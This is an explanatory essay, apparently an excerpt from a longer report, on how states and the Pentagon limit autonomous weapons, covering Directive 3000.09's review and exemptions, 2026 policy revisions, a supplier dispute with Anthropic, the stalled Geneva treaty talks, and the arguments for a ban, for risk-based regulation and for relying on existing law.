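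The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, using simulations that slow down a fast system, such as an automatic cyber defence, or speed up a slow one, such as an underwater surveillance craft, so that the commander could judge its behaviour at a human pace. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. It should also cover inaction. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded ship if doing so would reveal its own position.

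On the warship, a directive could let software fire at missiles and send radio warnings by itself, but require an officer's order before any attack on an aircraft. An investigator could later read what the captain had authorised and knew about the system. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be morally responsible for the result, so the captain should be fully briefed before signing the directive.

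Devitt acknowledges plentiful evidence that the medical precedent, advance care directives, often fails to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover what eventually happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a limited set of actions and won't depart from its plan. Limiting the machine's actions is a persuasive answer for narrow tasks, but a machine that can't depart from its plan will also carry out a bad one.

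A deeper difference between the two kinds of directive is that a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander accepts them largely on behalf of other people. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders don't put themselves at risk, and replies that they face legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those consequences may make commanders careful, but the passengers on an airliner still haven't agreed to the risk. A directive can establish who is responsible for their deaths without making the risk to them acceptable.

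Detailed plans also fail in war. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a rigid, phased plan nearly led to a British disaster. Many Western forces prefer mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this approach to machines, because they think insisting on close control assumes that machines have little autonomy. But mission command depends on trust, shared understanding and initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people.

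A directive could partly avoid the problem by lapsing when conditions no longer match the ones it describes, returning the machine to its default. The machine would need to detect that its situation had changed, which means detecting when its own readings are untrustworthy. Devitt notes that researchers have compared this task to a problem in cognitive science that may have no solution.

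## What limits on autonomous weapons have states set, and what do they dispute?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon. The United States has its own policy, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In June 2026 the president ordered another revision. In November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

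### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in 2023, sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons but does not ban any particular one. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office behind the revision, made this point to reporters at the time, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive's main condition is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define the phrase, which American diplomats explained in 2016 was deliberately vague, according to Just Security, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so a captain who switches on an automatic defence for an hour, in waters she knows are empty of civilians, may have exercised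 enough judgement even if the software then picks every target. This flexibility is sensible, since the certainty an attack requires also varies with the situation. But the directive gives officials no way to settle disagreements about whether a weapon complies.

The directive's testing rules are more concrete. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. A weapon that could destroy an airliner therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could only waste an interceptor. Engineers must retest the weapon after changing its software, and its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for further tests. The directive also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures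 for them.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for urgent military need.

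### Which weapons escape the review

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets, from this senior review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship, or an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against urgent or very large attacks, provided they attack only equipment and not people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming, are exempt too.

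The table applies these rules to five cases, using the regrets from earlier sections where they exist.

| System | Senior review? | What a mistaken attack costs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised software that fires at missiles approaching a crewed ship | Exempt | An interceptor, with a regret of 1 |
| The same software firing at an attacking aircraft | Apparently exempt | Up to 300 if the aircraft is an airliner |
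| Supervised software that protects an uncrewed vessel from aircraft | Apparently exempt | Up to 300, to save a vessel with a regret of 5 |
| A cruise missile aimed at a building that planners selected | Exempt | Everyone inside, as at Minab |
| A drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them unsupervised | Required | Whoever is at the site |

The first exemption for defensive systems is easy to justify when the target is a missile, which has nobody aboard and could kill much of a ship's crew if it gets through. But in military usage "materiel" also includes aircraft and vehicles, whether or not anyone is inside them. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 would probably have qualified for the exemption, since operators supervised them and they were defending against what looked like missiles.

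The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify. An uncrewed vessel needs much stronger evidence than the warship before it fires on a possible airliner, but the directive treats the two alike. Exempt weapons must still follow the other rules on testing and human judgement, but no senior official has to consider whether protecting the vessel is worth the risk.

The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, the directive does not settle whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or are choosing targets themselves. The swarm would be an autonomous weapon only in the second case.

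Software that recommends targets without being part of a weapon falls outside the directive. The review therefore depends mainly on who or what selects the target at the last step, and errors made earlier can go unreviewed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring software such as Maven under the rules, but a review of Maven alone might have missed the outdated record of the school, which was in a separate database.

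The Pentagon has not disclosed how often officials have used the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or perhaps the prospect of a review led designers to keep an operator in control. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

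### Does the Pentagon follow its own rules?

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's wider strategy for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the division responsible for that strategy had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. As of April, 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

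The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But without monitoring, the Pentagon would not learn that a weapon was making more mistakes in the field than in testing. The duty to retest in new conditions would also have little effect, because nobody would know that the conditions had changed.

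### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV republished its story. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

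The change matters most when nobody answers in time, for example, when the machine proposes attacking a target that is 88 per cent likely to be hostile and the officer is busy.

| Case | Expected regret if silence means hold fire | Expected regret if silence means attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching the warship | 88 | 36 |
| Building that threatens nobody, where a day's delay has a regret of 3 | 2.6 | 36 |

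Monitoring is better for the warship but much worse for the building. Targeting doctrine covers both planned and urgent strikes, so it would be a mistake to adopt monitoring for both just because missile defence requires it.

Doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon, and the Pentagon denies that it has given up human control. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That claim is about current practice, and the directive would allow officials to approve something different.

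On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum holds commanders accountable, but its public text does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is reasonable for most software, but a missile strike cannot be corrected afterwards.

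Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Annual reviews could help, since rules written for one generation of software may not suit the next. But they also give officials a regular chance to loosen rules that have caused delays.

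It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive, which was due by 3 September. On 16 September, Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the policy on human judgement. The Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no update exists.

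Other changes that autumn were meant to field weapons faster. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The deaths at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba are a good reason to count missed threats explicitly. But an official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to a central task force, and ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for one who approves a request. If there is none, officials have a personal reason to approve doubtful systems. The memorandum does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations.

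Two days later, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may require a new law.

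The command would help the military field many more weapons, so any fault they shared would do more harm, though it would not by itself change what a weapon may do. A Senate proposal for a similar command would also give it authority over operational testing, so an organisation whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would help decide whether they were ready.

Congress may put some of the Pentagon's rules into law. Provisions in the draft annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The provisions refer to human judgement but do not specify what it involves. Incident reports could be the most useful part, because they would give outsiders some of the error data they now lack. As of 17 November, the two chambers had not agreed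 on a final bill, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the drafts expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and one of its suppliers have also disagreed over who may set these limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, provides tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military has used them in its operations in Iran. In February 2026 the two clashed over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other issues. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

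The first argument is about error rates and could stop applying if the software improved, but the second could still hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than people do.

The administration believes that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use AI within the law. The June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

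A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a commander has not, so the commander should treat its warning about reliability as serious evidence. But the developer has no special authority to decide how many sailors' lives are worth risking to protect an airliner. A supplier that could switch off a ship's defences during a raid could cause the ship to miss a threat, with catastrophic results. A contract that ruled out certain uses from the start would avoid that danger, because the navy would know not to rely on the software for them.

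### Two more years of treaty talks

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead asked a group of experts to develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on possible elements of the text but not on its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the experts' new mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible.

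The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would also prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. It counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The resolution had wider support partly because not every UN member has joined the convention, and because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little.

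According to A News, major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some governments believe existing law is enough. The convention works by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal that most members support.

Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either one. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence what other countries buy and export, but it would do less to reassure a navy whose main rival had not joined. In the delegation game, a navy had to be fairly confident that its rival was slow before it could safely stay slow itself, and even a rival's signature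 would not prove that the rival was slow.

### What each approach assumes about errors

| Approach | Assumption about error rates | Assumption about regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Machines will misjudge people too often, or their accuracy does not matter | Some mistaken attacks are too grave to trade against missed threats |
| Regulation by risk | Testers can measure errors in conditions close to war | Governments can compare harms and agree on limits |
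| Existing law | Commanders can know enough about a weapon to use it reasonably | Judging each attack separately is enough |

### The case for a ban on attacking people

A missile's speed and shape largely identify it, but whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing and why. That can change in a second if they surrender. The hearing that Army Times covered opened with an example from Kirkuk in 2004, where an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were a bridegroom's brothers, firing to celebrate his wedding.

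A sensor would probably have recorded a weapon and gunfire. Ellison's case is one anecdote, and soldiers in Kunar also used human judgement when they mistook girls cutting grass for fighters. But Ellison used evidence that an engineer would have struggled to list beforehand.

Fighters are also often a small minority of the people a weapon's sensors would pick up. If one person in 100 in a town is a fighter and a sensor is as accurate as the warship's, only about 16 per cent of the people it flags would be fighters. An uncrewed weapon would usually have little need to shoot on such weak evidence.

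Many supporters of the ban would keep it even if machines became accurate enough to remove the concern about errors, on the moral ground that Heyns gave. In the threshold formula, they refuse to assign a finite regret to a killing by such a machine. A clear prohibition also has a practical advantage, because governments do not have to trust each other's test results. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that hunt people.

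The main drawback of a ban, and Heller's main objection, is that it would also rule out attacks in which a machine would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The case for a ban is weakest where nearly everyone present is a uniformed combatant, as on some front lines, though even there soldiers surrender and medics treat the wounded.

A ban on targeting people would also not cover the kind of error that killed the most people in the cases described earlier. The crew of the Vincennes aimed at an aircraft and the planners of the Minab strike chose a building, so machines doing the same would have been attacking objects. The Red Cross's proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons therefore matter as much as its proposed ban. Its call to prohibit unpredictable weapons also addresses regret more directly, since nobody can weigh a weapon's errors without some idea of how often it will make them.

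### The case for regulating by risk

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, argued at the same hearing that policymakers should consider more than how autonomous a system is. He wants them to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether investigators can later reconstruct its decisions. Statistical systems can give very different outputs when their inputs change slightly.

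This approach would make the rules strict where mistakes would do serious harm. It could allow the warship's software to fire at missiles, require an officer to decide whether to fire at aircraft, and demand a fresh check before a strike on a building, however the missile is guided. It could also cover software that only advises people. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. She wants tests to include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system.

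Regulators would need error rates, but there are no reliable ones for many systems. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, questioned how much the Pentagon was checking whether its thousands of strikes had hit the intended targets. A Defense Department inspector general's review, released in May 2026, found that funding had ended for a platform for managing data on civilian harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should record whether AI was involved. That would be an easy first step, although the reports would count only the errors that investigators discovered.

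A government could also meet a risk standard by changing the regret values it assigns to errors, without changing its weapons. If a navy raised the regret of a missed threat from 100 to 900, its attack threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, and it could call the same software safe enough. An international rule would therefore have to limit the regret values as well as the error rates, or directly set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. States still disagree about whether to have a treaty, so they are unlikely to agree on those numbers soon. National regulation is more realistic, and the American directive already contains a version of it, which requires testing to reflect the consequences of an unintended engagement.

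### The case for relying on existing law

The existing rules on civilians, proportionality and precautions apply regardless of the technology. Commanders are responsible for choosing to activate a weapon, and should not use one without good reason to think it can distinguish its targets. Defenders of this position worry that a treaty written now could prohibit future weapons that would protect civilians better than soldiers do.

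The argument can extend to weapons with a human "off the loop", meaning that nobody approves or supervises individual attacks. Software as accurate as the three-flag version makes so few mistakes that requiring an officer's approval could cause more harm than it prevents. People would still exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The case is persuasive for a narrow task with a well-measured error rate, such as stopping rockets over empty ground. It is much weaker if one hidden fault could affect every weapon at once, because a supervisor who does not improve routine decisions might still notice a serious failure and stop further attacks.

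A commander can judge a weapon reasonably only if someone has measured how it fails and told him. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The article does not set a maximum error rate or require states to publish their findings. A commander who received misleading test results might break no law when the weapon hits the wrong target.

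The law also applies to each attack separately. Suppose a weapon makes a mistake in 2 per cent of attacks, and a reasonable commander would accept that risk each time. Over 5,000 attacks it would make about 100 mistakes, possibly without any violation of the law. A government might accept that total if soldiers would have made 200 mistakes, but existing law does not require anyone to compare the two.

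Supporters of existing law can fairly reply that a treaty would not guarantee compliance either. The existing duty to verify targets did not prevent the Minab strike. A new treaty would have the same problem unless it also required states to record and disclose their weapons' errors.
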